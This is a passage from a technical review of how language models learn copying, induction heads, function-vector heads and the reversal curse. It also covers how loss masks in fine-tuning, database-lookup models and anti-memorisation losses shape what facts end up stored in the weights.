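If other kinds of in-context learning grow out of copying, weakening copying should damage them too. Şahin and colleagues tested their models on prompts with five worked examples. As expected, HAPAX did worse on extractive tasks, whose answers are in the prompt. The 1-billion-parameter models differed significantly on 24 of these tasks, and HAPAX did worse on 23 of them. When the task was to repeat the first of three listed words, the normal model was right 94.9% of the time and the HAPAX model 19.1%, which is below the 33% expected from picking one of the three at random.

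The researchers also used 34 abstractive tasks, such as naming a country's capital or translating a word into English. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so one of the five examples often has the same answer as the question. A model can then succeed by copying that answer. A second version of the test therefore left out examples with the same answer as the question.

| Tasks | Normal loss, any examples | HAPAX, any examples | Normal loss, answer excluded | HAPAX, answer excluded |
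|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and word length (8) | 28.6% | 27.3% | 25.7% | 31.7% |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3% | 39.8% | 30.3% | 39.9% |
| Facts and sequences (11) | 18.1% | 18.8% | 12.4% | 21.4% |
| Translation (8) | 4.3% | 6.1% | 4.3% | 6.1% |
| Judging whole passages (3) | 39.2% | 9.4% | 4.7% | 18.1% |
| All 34 | 20.6% | 19.5% | 15.1% | 22.1% |

When the examples in the prompt could include the answer, Şahin and colleagues found significant differences between HAPAX and the normal model on 22 tasks, and HAPAX did better on 13 of them. When the examples could not include the answer, HAPAX did better on 26 of 28. The normal model had clearly relied on copying in some tasks. On a task that asked which instrument a musician plays, with only four possible answers, it was right 23.9% of the time when the answer could appear in the examples and 0.0% when it could not.

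But excluding the answer also favours a model that avoids repeating what it has seen. The sentiment task has only two possible answers, so when the right one is excluded from the examples, all five show the wrong one. A model can then succeed by giving the answer the examples do not show. Excluding the right answer raised the HAPAX model's accuracy on this task from 17.4% to 36.8%. In a larger pair of models, with 2.8 billion parameters, the HAPAX model's accuracy rose from 28.8% to 86.7%. A tendency against copying would explain much of the improvement, though this conclusion is not in the paper.

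The fairest comparisons are on tasks whose answers rarely appear in the examples, because both versions of the test then give nearly the same result. HAPAX did at least as well as the normal model on most of these. It formed the past tense correctly 78.2% of the time against the normal model's 55.3%, and the plural 76.6% of the time against 63.9%, but it was worse at capitalising a word (59.0% against 78.2%). HAPAX can therefore learn such tasks with much weaker copying, but it isn't necessarily better at grammar, because even here the normal model may sometimes have repeated an answer from the wrong example. For most tasks, HAPAX's accuracy rose when the prompt contained five examples instead of one, so it was using the examples as well as its stored knowledge.

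HAPAX did not delay this ability either. In the two additional pairs of runs, accuracy with the answer excluded stayed below 3% until step 3,000 in both models and then rose at about the same rate.

The stricter mask lowered average accuracy on the 34 tasks further, to 10.9% with any examples and 12.8% with the answer excluded. Accuracy on the sentiment task was close to zero in both versions. This mask drops so many predictions that the model also loses much of the training signal unrelated to copying. The model still named 29.1% of capitals correctly, about as many as the normal model, and it was the best of the three at translation, with 7.9%. Şahin and colleagues suggest that words in different languages usually have embeddings different enough to escape the mask, so translations made up a larger share of the remaining training.

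The larger models showed the same pattern as the first pair. After training on 52.4 billion tokens, HAPAX scored 25.2% on the abstractive tasks against 23.0% for the normal model, and 30.3% against 18.4% with the answer excluded. It was significantly worse on all 28 extractive tasks. The researchers trained only one larger model of each kind and did not try the stricter mask at that size. They trained the smaller model with the random mask only to step 5,000, so its results don't show how masking a third of the tokens at random would affect few-shot tasks later in training.

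Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, did the reverse and gave models more practice at copying. They inserted short random sequences into the training text, each followed by a copy of itself. At the start of training, half of the texts began with such a pair, and this share fell steadily to zero by the end. Other models received reversed copies or a mixture of forward and reversed copies. All models of the same size used the same amount of computation, and the largest had 1 billion parameters.

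Training on the inserted sequences had little effect on scores on standard benchmarks with examples in the prompt. Among the largest models, the one trained only on natural text did best on 19 simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing one from a list. It also predicted ordinary text better, perhaps because the inserted sequences replaced some of the natural text in the other models' training data.

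Removing the top 2% of induction heads in each layer lowered this model's average score on the 19 tasks by 19.5%. The models with inserted sequences dropped by between 8.7% and 14.5%. Removing the same number of random heads changed each model's score by at most 4%. The extra copies did not make the models depend more on their induction heads. Sabry and Belz suggest that the early practice may have created several heads that could stand in for one another.

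### The heads that carry few-shot tasks

To complete "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", a model has to carry the relation from the examples to the last position. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* found that a few attention heads do this. Their outputs add up to a function vector, a compact representation of the task the examples demonstrate.

In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Kayo Yin and Jacob Steinhardt compared these function-vector heads with induction heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. They identified them by patching:

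1. For each task, they ran the model on many prompts with ten correct examples and averaged the output of every head.
2. They shuffled the answers in the examples, so that the prompts no longer showed what the task was.
3. They replaced one head's output with its average from the correct prompts and measured how much more likely the right answer became.

The researchers repeated this over many tasks to give each head a function-vector score. When they added up the average outputs of the top 2% of heads and inserted the sum a third of the way through the network, most models recovered most of the accuracy lost to the shuffling.

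In seven of the 12 models, no head was in both the top 2% by this score and the top 2% by prefix matching. In the other five, the two groups overlapped by 5% to 15%. But the two scores were correlated. In most models, function-vector heads had higher prefix-matching scores than at least 90% of all heads.

Because of this correlation, an ablation can overstate how much induction heads contribute to few-shot accuracy. When Yin and Steinhardt removed the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores, accuracy on 19 few-shot tasks fell by more than when they removed random heads. When they kept the top function-vector heads and removed only other induction heads, accuracy in models with more than 1 billion parameters fell about as much as it did with random heads removed. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy considerably. The two kinds of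 head mattered about equally only in the smallest model.

By contrast, in models with at least 345 million parameters, removing induction heads shrank the drop in loss between the 50th and the 500th token more than removing function-vector heads did. This difference narrowed as models grew. Training with HAPAX likewise made the drop much smaller but did little harm to performance on abstractive tasks.

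*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* had attributed a larger role to induction heads. In two models with 8 and 20 billion parameters, removing a small share of these heads lowered accuracy on abstract patterns by up to about 32%, to near random guessing. On language tasks, it removed nearly all the accuracy gained from having examples in the prompt. Yin and Steinhardt argue that earlier ablations of this kind also removed heads that carry function vectors. The same objection may apply to Sabry and Belz's ablations, which did not separate the two kinds of head.

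Induction heads could be a necessary stage in a model's development even if they contribute little to few-shot tasks in the finished model. Yin and Steinhardt followed seven models through 143,000 training steps. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads started with high prefix-matching scores, which declined as their function-vector scores rose, and no head changed in the opposite direction.

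The researchers consider two explanations. Induction heads may be an early version of function-vector heads, which work better and so replace them. Or function-vector heads may combine induction with another mechanism, so that their prefix-matching scores fall as they perform more functions. The first explanation does not account for the function-vector heads that never had high prefix-matching scores. The second is hard to reconcile with the ablations, in which function-vector heads with low prefix-matching scores were also important.

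Changing the training can help test whether function-vector heads need the early burst of strong induction heads, which cannot be settled just by watching heads change. Function-vector heads also formed in the HAPAX model, and removing them hurt its performance on abstractive tasks more than removing the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. A model can therefore develop function-vector heads without that early burst. But the HAPAX model still had weak matching heads and some ability to copy, so the experiment does not show that function-vector heads could develop without any induction.

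## What is learned when only the answer tokens are scored?

Many laboratory studies of binding leave out far more of the loss than HAPAX does. They score only the answer to a final question, such as "tall" after "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob". An induction circuit still needs a previous-token head to operate at the earlier words, even though the predictions there are not scored.

### How the gradient reaches earlier words

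Take a two-layer model with one head in each layer. Training works backwards from the answer to find how each weight should change:

1. The loss depends on the second head's output at the final "Bob". Let u be the direction in which a small change to that output lowers the loss fastest.
2. The output o is an average of the values v_j at all five positions, with attention weights a_j. Raising the attention score of position j lowers the loss at a rate of a_j × u · (v_j − o). The rate is positive where the value helps more than the average does. This is the case at "tall", once the output layer can turn that value into a higher logit for "tall".
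3. The score for "tall" depends on the key at "tall", which the model computes from the vector that the first layer left there. The gradient therefore reaches that vector too.
4. The first head wrote part of that vector. If it attends more to the word before "tall", the vector contains more information about "Bob", and the key matches the query better. Training thus increases the first head's attention to the previous word.

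Only the second layer's outputs at the first four words get no gradient, because they don't affect the loss. The model uses the same weights at every position, so training on the final answer also changes its predictions at unscored positions.

*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) splits the gradient for the vector at one position into three parts. The direct part comes from predicting the next token. Pre-caching comes from later predictions that read the vector through attention. Circuit sharing comes from paths that bypass the vector but change the weights that compute it. An answer-only loss removes the direct part at every position except the last.

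Their experiment removed pre-caching instead, by blocking the gradient that flows back through attention to other positions. Each text began with ten random tokens. The next ten were drawn from whichever tokens had most often followed "A" in the first ten, so the model needed something like an induction head. Blocking the gradient lowered accuracy on the eleventh token from 0.99 to 0.76. The vocabulary had only three tokens, so guesses were often right. Blocking the gradient did not hurt performance on a task that only required finding the most common token, which takes a single layer of attention.

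In another version, a separate set of weights processed the first ten tokens. Those weights could learn nothing useful from predicting random tokens, but the model still reached 1.00. Rofin and colleagues traced the model's record of the preceding token mainly to pre-caching. When one set of weights processed the whole text, the source of that record was less clear, and the model may have learned a shortcut.

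In ordinary text, a previous-token head can also help predict the next word. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024), which introduced the term pre-caching, found that small language models mostly carried forward information already useful for the next token, and that pre-caching became more important in larger models. Rofin and colleagues found a substantial effect even in tiny models trained on children's stories, where blocking the gradient raised the loss from 2.53 to 3.29 but hardly affected what the models recorded about grammar.

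### Three directions that make an induction head

In a November 2025 study, Muşat and colleagues used an answer-only loss to track how an induction head forms during training. Each prompt listed N items with their labels, then repeated one item. The items and labels were random vectors, drawn anew for each prompt. The model had two attention layers with one head each, and it kept the outputs of different layers in separate parts of its vectors instead of adding them together.

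If the weights start at zero and training uses the average gradient over all possible prompts, 19 numbers describe the model throughout training, even though it has 458,752 weights when its vectors have length 128. Only three of the 19 numbers grew large in the experiments, and together they form an induction head. They correspond to α (attention to the previous token), β (matching) and γ (output) in the later model with stored pairs. When training could change only these three, the head formed slightly sooner.

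They always emerge in the reverse order, as the three memories did in the model of Bietti and colleagues:

- **γ first.** Attention is even at the start, and the average over the prompt already includes the right label. The label's share shrinks as the list grows, so γ takes a time proportional to N.
- **β second.** Even attention in the first layer already leaves a faint tag. At "friendly", the average covers "Alice friendly" and contains no "Bob". At "tall", it covers "Alice friendly Bob tall", so a quarter of it is "Bob". A question about Bob therefore matches "tall" better. Likewise, "Alice" makes up half the average at "friendly" but only a quarter at "tall". The second head can learn from these differences before the first head has learned anything, but they are small, and β takes a time proportional to N².
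- **α last.** Once the second head uses the tag, making it clearer lowers the loss directly, and α grows quickly.

The total time is also proportional to N², so in long lists, twice as many pairs take about four times as long. The exponent of 2 is close to the 2.25 that other researchers fitted to recall experiments. The proof assumes that only α, β and γ can change, that all vectors are at right angles to each other, and that the question is always about the last pair. The model can't learn to look at the last place in the list, because each prompt uses new random position vectors.

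In these prompts, the answer is the only thing a model can predict. The other items and labels are random, so scoring them would add little except noise. In ordinary text, a model learns grammar, word frequencies and fixed pairs from the other predictions, and all of these can affect when an induction head forms. We therefore can't infer from the N² result how much an answer-only loss would speed up or slow down learning on real text.

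### How recall benchmarks count answers

Associative-recall benchmarks test the same skill. In the standard version, a model reads a list such as "A 6 I 9 C 7 P 1 S 4 D 2" and must give the value for one key, such as "C". The multi-query version asks for several values from the same list and uses about 8,000 tokens instead of about 50. *Revisiting Associative Recall in Modern Recurrent Models* (Okpekpe and Orvieto, 2025) uses the multi-query version in most of its experiments. The benchmark score counts only accuracy on the requested values, not on the rest of the list, whichever tokens the training loss included.

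Two-layer transformers solved the task in every setting. A one-layer transformer recalled about one pair on average, however wide it was. In one comparison, adding a short convolution that mixed each token with its neighbours before the attention step raised its accuracy from 2% to 99%. Applying the convolution to the keys alone was enough, much as in Olsson and colleagues' experiment, which blended each key with the one before it. The state space model Mamba solved the task with a single layer, but only within a narrow range of learning rates. An architecture that can do the task may therefore score poorly on the benchmark because its training failed.

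Controlled comparisons of answer-only and all-token training on the same binding task are hard to find. When Bietti and colleagues scored only the predictable output characters, they also removed the feed-forward layer, so any difference from their other versions could come from either change. The best-controlled evidence comes from fine-tuning studies in which researchers changed only the prompt's weight in the loss, but they measured general performance rather than binding.

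### Learning a pair in one direction only

A loss term also trains recall in only one direction. When a model trains on "Tom Smith's wife is Mary Stone", one term trains it to predict "Mary" from text that contains "Tom Smith". No term trains it to predict "Tom" from "Mary", because "Mary" comes later in the sentence and is not yet in the context when the model predicts "Tom". In an associative memory, training on the sentence adds the outer product of Mary's value and Tom's key, but answering "Who is Mary Stone's husband?" requires the outer product of Tom's value and Mary's key.

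In 2023, Berglund and colleagues showed that language models often fail such reversed questions, a failure they called the reversal curse. It affects pairs stored in the weights. In *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), Jeon, Shin and colleagues note that strong models can often answer the reversed question when the prompt states the fact. They also describe a 2024 proof by Zhu and colleagues that, in a simplified one-layer model, training on "A is B" brings the probability of B after A close to 1, while the probability of A after B never rises above random guessing.

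A transformer can learn to reverse facts if it has a consistent representation of each entity (a person or thing). Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained models on facts in both directions about one group of entities and in only one direction about another. They tested the second group in the missing direction. When each entity was a single token with its own embedding, the mean reciprocal rank of the right answer was between 0.81 and 0.98. (This measure is 1 if the right answer always ranks first and 0.5 if it always ranks second.) When each entity had a two-token name, like a first and last name, the models got none of the reversed facts right.

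Wang and Sun suggest two causes. A model may represent an entity one way in its lower layers, when it reads the name, and another way in its upper layers, when it predicts the name. Names that share a token also share some of the weights that produce their representations, so learning about one person changes the representation of another. Both suggestions fit a further experiment, in which the model predicted a representation of the whole entity instead of the next token. This model could reverse facts, but got worse as more entities shared each token. A special memory layer that kept the names apart helped much more than a wider model did. But Wang and Sun had to tell the model where each name ended, and they assumed that each name belonged to exactly one entity.

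Earlier remedies mostly change what the loss rewards. Some researchers reverse or reorder parts of the training text, so that "Mary" sometimes comes before "Tom". Others train models to predict missing words from the text on both sides. Wang and Sun object that these methods teach the second direction separately instead of making the model store both directions as one fact.

### Filling gaps from both sides

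A masked diffusion model is trained to predict tokens that have been randomly replaced with a mask token, using the visible text on both sides. To generate text, it starts with a fully masked sequence and fills it in over several steps. Unlike a loss mask, this mask hides tokens from the model, and the loss is computed on those hidden tokens.

Hiding A in "A is B" rewards the model for recovering A from B. That still isn't quite the reversed question, because B comes after the gap in training and before it in "B is A". Jeon and colleagues explain the transfer with a one-layer model, in which a visible B adds the following to the logit of A at the gap:

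contribution = (attention from the gap to B) × Y(A, B)

Y(A, B) measures how strongly B supports A. If position affects only the attention scores, it is the same whether B comes before or after the gap, so training in one order raises it for both. But left-to-right training on "A is B" raises Y(B, A) instead, which doesn't help recover A from B.

In their experiment, each text contained a lowercase letter followed somewhere later by its capital, with filler in between and around them. Depending on the length of the text, the masked model recovered the lowercase letter 34% to 56% of the time when the order was reversed. A left-to-right model had over 99% accuracy in the trained order and 0% in reverse. The way the masked model encoded position made a large difference:

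| Position encoding | Reverse accuracy, 10 tokens | Reverse accuracy, 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Added to the token's vector | 11.5% | 27.8% |
| Rotates queries and keys (RoPE) | 43.1% | 55.7% |
| Adds a distance term to the score (ALiBi) | 99.8% | 99.5% |

In the first row, position also changes the value that attention copies, so the model cannot store a single Y(A, B) for all positions. LLaDA, a large masked diffusion model, also showed some transfer. Fine-tuning it on parent-child statements in one order steadily raised the probability of the right name in the other order, though that probability stayed lower than in the trained order.

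These experiments test fixed pairs. In *Induction in Both Directions*, Catruna and Radoi (2026) tested pairs that appear only in the prompt, comparing small masked diffusion models with left-to-right models of the same design. They repeated a sequence of 256 random tokens, hid some tokens in one copy and measured how much the other copy raised the log-probability of the correct token. Two-layer diffusion models gained 4.13 when the intact copy came first and 4.07 when it came second. Either gain makes the correct token about 60 times as likely. One-layer models of both kinds gained almost nothing.

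The circuit differs from an ordinary induction head because every gap has the same embedding, whatever word is missing. In "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob [gap]", the gap provides no name to look up. A previous-token head first has to write "Bob came before" at the gap, and it writes the same tag at "tall". A second-layer head then matches the two tags and copies "tall". Next-token heads write similar tags for the word on the right.

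Catruna and Radoi replaced the output of one head at a time with its average over prompts without repetition. The table gives the range over three models of each depth, slightly simplified for this analysis:

| | Two layers | Three layers |
|---|---|---|
| Gain, intact copy first | 3.54 to 3.88 | 4.51 to 4.73 |
| Gain, intact copy second | 3.70 to 3.84 | 4.48 to 4.85 |
| Loss of gain without the main previous-token head | 2.07 to 2.47 | 3.00 to 3.30 |
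| Loss of gain without the main next-token head | 1.62 to 2.11 | 2.16 to 3.30 |

The two losses can add up to more than the whole gain, because both ablations disrupt the same copying step. Ablating heads that attend two words away caused smaller losses, of 0.4 to 0.7.

The researchers also tested cases where the word to the left of the gap matched one earlier passage and the word to the right matched another, each with a different answer. The models gave the two answers almost equal probability. Removing the previous-token head shifted the prediction towards the answer supported by the right-hand word, and removing the next-token head had the opposite effect.

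Diffusion models, which train on context from both sides, were worse at induction from the left alone than left-to-right models. When two-layer diffusion models could see only the four words to the left of the gap, they gained 2.23, compared with 3.46 for the left-to-right models. When they could also see the four words to the right, they gained 4.39. None of these models had MLPs, and the tests used random tokens, so the circuit may look different in a large model that reads ordinary text.

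### Fine-tuning without scoring the prompt

Developers often use something like an answer-only loss when they fine-tune a model to follow instructions. Each example has a prompt and a response, and the loss covers only the response. *Command A* (2025), a report on a language model for businesses, describes this practice. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reasons: scoring the prompt wastes part of the gradient and may lead the model to memorise prompts instead of learning to answer them.

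Experiments only partly support this advice. Huerta-Enochian and Ko (2024), in *Instruction Fine-Tuning*, varied the weight of prompt tokens in the loss, where 0 excludes them and 1 counts them fully. For training data with short responses, weights between 0.01 and 0.5 worked better for multiple-choice questions and short answers. Weights near 1 worked better for long answers.

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions*, found that scoring the prompt helped most when prompts were long and responses short, or when there were few training examples. In the best case, it more than doubled the score on one instruction-following benchmark. They attribute the improvement to less overfitting. When responses are short or examples are few, a response-only loss covers few tokens, and the model can fit them too closely.

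*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) tested five models on three datasets and also found that a low to moderate loss weight on the prompt worked best. Excluding the prompt from the loss often made models less robust to changes in the prompt's wording. But the effect of including it can be small. In *Improving Multilingual Math Reasoning for African Languages* (2025), otherwise identical training runs scored 39.4 on average with the prompt in the loss and 38.7 without it. Without English and French, the averages were 31.8 and 29.7.

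A model can still learn from a prompt that the loss excludes. It can learn which parts of a question matter and how to represent them for the answer, but it is not directly trained to predict the prompt's words. Benchmarks of answer quality barely test the ability to predict prompt text, so they provide little evidence about whether a model has memorised a fact that appeared only in its training prompts.

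The gap is easier to see in diffusion models, which could in principle fill in a prompt from its response. *Unlocking Prompt Infilling Capability for Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that the usual fine-tuning hides only response tokens, so it trains the model to recover responses from prompts and never the reverse. iLLaDA, described in *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), is instead fine-tuned on prompts and responses joined into one long text, where any token can be hidden.

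## Can a loss mask decide whether a fact is memorised or looked up?

If training never scores a model's prediction of Napoleon's birth date, it does little to make the model memorise the date, so the model needs another source for it. In *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026) trained models to query a database of facts and used a loss mask to leave the returned values out of the loss. They call these models limited memory language models (LMLMs).

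### One annotated sentence

The training text might contain the sentence "Napoleon was born on August 15, 1769." Before training, another language model inserts a database query in front of the date, together with the value that the database returns:

Napoleon was born on [Napoleon, Birth Date → August 15, 1769] August 15, 1769.

Four special tokens mark the parts of the query. The date now appears twice, and the mask treats the two copies differently:

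| Part of the text | In the loss? | What it trains |
|---|---|---|
| "Napoleon was born on" | yes | ordinary language |
| The query: "Napoleon", "Birth Date" | yes | when to look something up, and what |
| The returned date and the end marker | no | nothing directly |
| The date in the sentence itself | yes | using the returned value |

When the finished model writes a query, the program pauses it, fetches the value and adds it to the text. The model then continues.

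The second date is still in the loss, but by then the model can copy it from the context, so training puts little pressure on it to memorise the date. The database thus lets the model treat a fixed pair like a context-bound one. HAPAX would do nearly the reverse, scoring the first date and dropping most of the second from the loss.

Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4o annotate a small sample of their text, then trained a model with 8 billion parameters on that sample to annotate the rest. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts. Given a query, the database returns the value of the most similar entry, or "unknown" if nothing is similar enough.

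### Better predictions and more accurate facts

The researchers trained LMLMs with 124 to 382 million parameters on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, which each model read eight times. They compared them with standard models of the same design, trained on the same text without queries. The table gives each model's perplexity on new text (the exponential of the average loss per token, so lower is better).

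| Model | Standard | LMLM, own queries | LMLM, query tokens counted | LMLM, perfect queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 14.1 | 11.8 | 10.8 | 9.1 |
| Llama 2, 176M | 8.5 | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5.8 |
| GPT-2, 355M | 12.2 | 9.9 | 9.2 | 7.9 |
| Llama 2, 382M | 7.7 | 6.3 | 6.1 | 5.2 |

The column that counts the query tokens gives the fairest comparison, because it includes the model's decisions about when and what to look up. In the test with the model's own queries, the researchers fixed the position of each query, and that position alone can reveal that a name or a date comes next. None of the columns counts the returned values.

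For factual accuracy, FactScore measures the share of statements in a generated biography that a trusted source supports. T-REx asks a model to complete a sentence with a missing fact. An earlier version of the paper, *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge* (Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues, 2025), also gives both scores with the database switched off:

| Model | FactScore, standard | FactScore, LMLM, off | FactScore, LMLM, on | T-REx, standard | T-REx, LMLM, off | T-REx, LMLM, on |
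|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124M | 10.7 | 14.9 | 20.6 | 41.2 | 32.0 | 54.6 |
| Llama 2, 176M | 10.1 | 11.3 | 30.6 | 46.3 | 34.9 | 54.1 |
| GPT-2, 355M | 14.4 | 10.4 | 23.9 | 44.9 | 36.4 | 58.7 |
| Llama 2, 382M | 14.0 | 12.8 | 31.9 | 52.0 | 38.5 | 58.1 |

With its database, the largest LMLM came close to the ordinary Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, which scored 34.0 and 60.5. On PopQA questions about obscure people and things, the four LMLMs got about half right, while the standard models got between 19% and 25%. The LMLMs did no worse than the standard models on tests of general language skills, but both kinds of model scored only about six or seven points above chance on those tests.

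### Separating the mask from the database

Switching off the database leaves the weights unchanged, so the drop in each score measures the effect of database access, not of the mask. Comparing against the standard models doesn't isolate the mask's effect either, because their training data contained no queries.

A clean test of the mask would train two models on the same annotated text, one with the returned values in the loss and one without, and then question both with the database off. The main experiments don't include such a pair. The closest is a fine-tuning experiment on facts about invented authors. The model quickly got better at predicting the returned values with the normal loss, but its loss on them stayed high with the mask. Zhao and colleagues saw no significant difference on the other tokens, including the names and relations in the queries. So the mask stopped the model from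 learning to produce the values inside a query, even though it saw them many times, but the experiment compared only losses and didn't test the model's answers to questions.

Retrieval can also help without a mask. When the researchers gave an ordinary GPT-2 model with 355 million parameters relevant passages from Wikipedia, its T-REx score rose from 28.4 to 75.8, above the LMLM's 58.7. Its FactScore rose less, from 15.2 to 20.1, which is below the LMLM's 23.9. Zhao and colleagues point out that the T-REx sentences come from Wikipedia, so a search of Wikipedia often finds the exact sentence.

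LMLMs also store some facts in their weights. With the database off, they completed 32% to 39% of the T-REx sentences correctly, against 41% to 52% for the standard models. Some of these answers may be guesses, since only a limited number of occupations are likely to follow "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian". On FactScore, the two smallest LMLMs did slightly better than the standard models even without the database.

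### Deleting a fact

Removing a fact from ordinary weights is difficult, but an LMLM's owner can remove one by deleting its database entry. Zhao and colleagues tested this on TOFU, a benchmark with 200 invented authors and 20 questions about each. They fine-tuned a model with 1 billion parameters on the annotated facts and then deleted the entries for 5% of the data. A statistical test found no significant difference between this model and one never trained on the deleted facts, and the model kept its other abilities. A leading method that removes facts by changing the weights made the model worse at other questions. The test result doesn't prove that the two models are the same, and because it covers the whole set, it can't show what happened to any particular fact.

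Raeesi and Roed (2026), in *Auditing Forgetting in Limited Memory Language Models*, tested individual facts in the published LMLM with 382 million parameters, using its original database and twelve small ones of their own. They compared the model's answers with the fact in the database, with the fact deleted, and with the fact deleted and lookup switched off. In the last condition, the model gave the deleted answer in 0.11% of 12,228 cases, or about 13 times.

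More answers survived deletion when lookup stayed on, at a rate of 0.7% with the original database and 13.6% with databases that contained reworded versions of the facts. In one case, the researchers deleted Washington, D.C. as the capital of the United States, but the model's query found a remaining entry that listed it as the seat of the country's government. Deleting a fact therefore requires finding everything in the database that implies it.

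The figure of 0.11% probably understates what the weights contain. With lookup off, the database returns the word "unknown", and a model trained to use returned values may follow it. In the T-REx test, where the model continues the sentence normally if no entry matches, the same model completed 38.5% of sentences without its database. The questions differed too, so we can't tell how much of the gap comes from the word "unknown". Raeesi and Roed also didn't run a standard model on their test, so it doesn't show how many answers an unmasked model of this size would give.

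### Lookup in a model that has already memorised

An LMLM learns to look things up from the start of training. Crespin, Suchanek and Holzenberger (2026), in *KARLA*, taught already trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters to do the same, although their weights already held many facts. They used an existing knowledge base instead of extracting one from text. For each of 99 relations, such as population or birthplace, they sampled at least a thousand facts and had GPT-5 mini write paragraphs containing the facts and the queries for them. The loss mask again covered the returned values. In 10% of queries, they replaced the value with a failure signal so that the model learned to fall back on its own memory when a lookup failed.

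The table compares the smallest and largest models. In the second row, every query failed. In the third, an ordinary Qwen3 model retrieved the relevant facts from the knowledge base in its prompt.

| Setting | PopQA, 0.6B | PopQA, 8B | FactScore, 0.6B | FactScore, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 16.4 | 27.3 | 22.8 | 26.4 |
| KARLA, empty knowledge base | 17.7 | 27.2 | 23.2 | 35.9 |
| Facts in the prompt | 54.5 | 58.7 | 53.1 | 58.2 |
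| KARLA | 78.6 | 80.6 | 53.0 | 57.3 |

On PopQA, KARLA with an empty knowledge base did about as well as the original model, so fine-tuning with the mask had neither added nor erased much factual memory. KARLA's lead over putting facts in the prompt depended partly on short descriptions of the people and things in the question, which it took from the knowledge base. Without these descriptions, the smallest model scored 56.0 on PopQA.

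A second experiment tested whether the model would use new entries that contradicted what it had memorised. Crespin and colleagues took 400 entities and replaced all the facts about each one with those of another entity of the same type, so that Paris might receive the population and area of London. KARLA, with 4 billion parameters, gave the new answer 96.1% of the time without further training. The same Qwen3 model with the new facts in its prompt did so 87.3% of the time. For the best-known quarter of the entities, the prompted model's rate fell to 77.8%, while KARLA's was 95.6%. A memorised answer can therefore remain in the weights but rarely interfere if the model has been trained to rely on the lookup. It is unclear how much of this is due to the mask, because none of the main comparisons kept the queries and computed the loss on the returned values.

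### Why lookup escapes the limit on memory

Weights hold about 2 bits per parameter. Crespin and colleagues cite 2025 theoretical work by Houliston and colleagues that favours lookup over memorising because of limits like this one. The LMLM database has 54.6 million facts with 16.2 million different values, and choosing one value takes about 24 bits. If the values were random, the whole database would take roughly 1.3 billion bits and need about 650 million parameters, far more than the largest LMLM has. Real facts are more predictable, so this is an upper estimate.

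A model that looks facts up needs to store only the lookup procedure. It copies the name from the text, chooses a relation and uses the result the database returns. Adding another million people to the database doesn't make this procedure harder to store, though similar entries may become easier to confuse. The facts still take up space, but they do so in the database, where space is plentiful.

KARLA's training fits this account. With up to 100 facts per relation in the training text, the models almost never wrote a correct query. Accuracy jumped at 500 facts per relation and levelled off at 1,000 for all four model sizes, although the knowledge base has over 100 million facts. In queries about new entities, the finished models wrote the right name more than 99% of the time. They chose the right relation less often, in 87% to 91% of queries, and this choice still draws on knowledge in the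 weights.

### Masks against word-for-word recall

The LMLM mask depends on another model to find the facts. The goldfish loss, introduced by Hans and colleagues to reduce recitation, doesn't need another model because it chooses which tokens to mask pseudo-randomly. If it drops one token in four from the loss, a passage of 100 tokens has about 25 gaps that the trained model has to guess. Even if the model guesses each one correctly with a probability of 0.9, it will recite the whole passage only about 7% of the time.

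The mask must leave the same tokens out of the loss each time a passage recurs. If training chose new tokens to leave out each time, then after ten readings all but about one token in a million would have been in the loss at least once. A fixed pseudo-random rule keeps the choice the same.

Li, Larson and Leach (2026), in *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss*, keep every token in the loss but change its weight. Before rescaling, the weight is

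weight = (times the token appears in this passage) × (1 + ln((1 + N)/(1 + n)))

where N is the number of recent passages and n is how many of them contain the token. The aim is to give distinctive words more weight and common ones less.

To test recitation, the researchers hid 100 Wikipedia passages in a much larger training set and repeated each one ten times. They gave the model the beginning of a passage and measured the longest run of tokens it reproduced exactly. When they fine-tuned all the weights of a model with 1.1 billion parameters, the new loss shortened this run from an average of 8.3 tokens to 3.5. The longest run overall fell from 128 tokens to 18. Perplexity on new text also improved.

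In five models where training changed only a small set of added weights, the average reduction was 14%. But those models recited very little even with the normal loss, with average runs of two to five tokens.

Li and colleagues' explanation of why the method works is less certain. With 128 recent passages, as in the recitation test, the second factor is 1 for a word that appears in all of them and about 5.2 for a word that appears in only one. The first factor can outweigh this difference. If "the" occurs six times in a passage, it gets a weight of 6, more than a rare name gets for a single appearance. The formula may therefore raise the weight of some common words instead of lowering it.

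Neither method is designed to keep facts out of the weights. The goldfish loss still trains the model on three quarters of a passage, and Li and colleagues' loss is meant to count distinctive words more heavily, which are often the names that make up a fact. A model could stop reciting a passage about Napoleon and still correctly state when he was born.

### Facts that appear elsewhere

A loss mask removes individual predictions from the loss, so if it misses another sentence that states the same fact, training on that sentence still rewards memorising it. Suppose the annotator finds 90% of all mentions. A fact with ten mentions keeps one in the loss, and eight passes over the text give the model eight exposures. A fact with a thousand mentions keeps a hundred, which gives 800 exposures. Allen-Zhu and Li's models had stored about 1 bit per parameter after 100 exposures. Imperfect masking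 should therefore keep rare facts out of the weights far better than common ones. Consistent with this, Raeesi and Roed's few leaked answers seemed to involve mostly well-known names.

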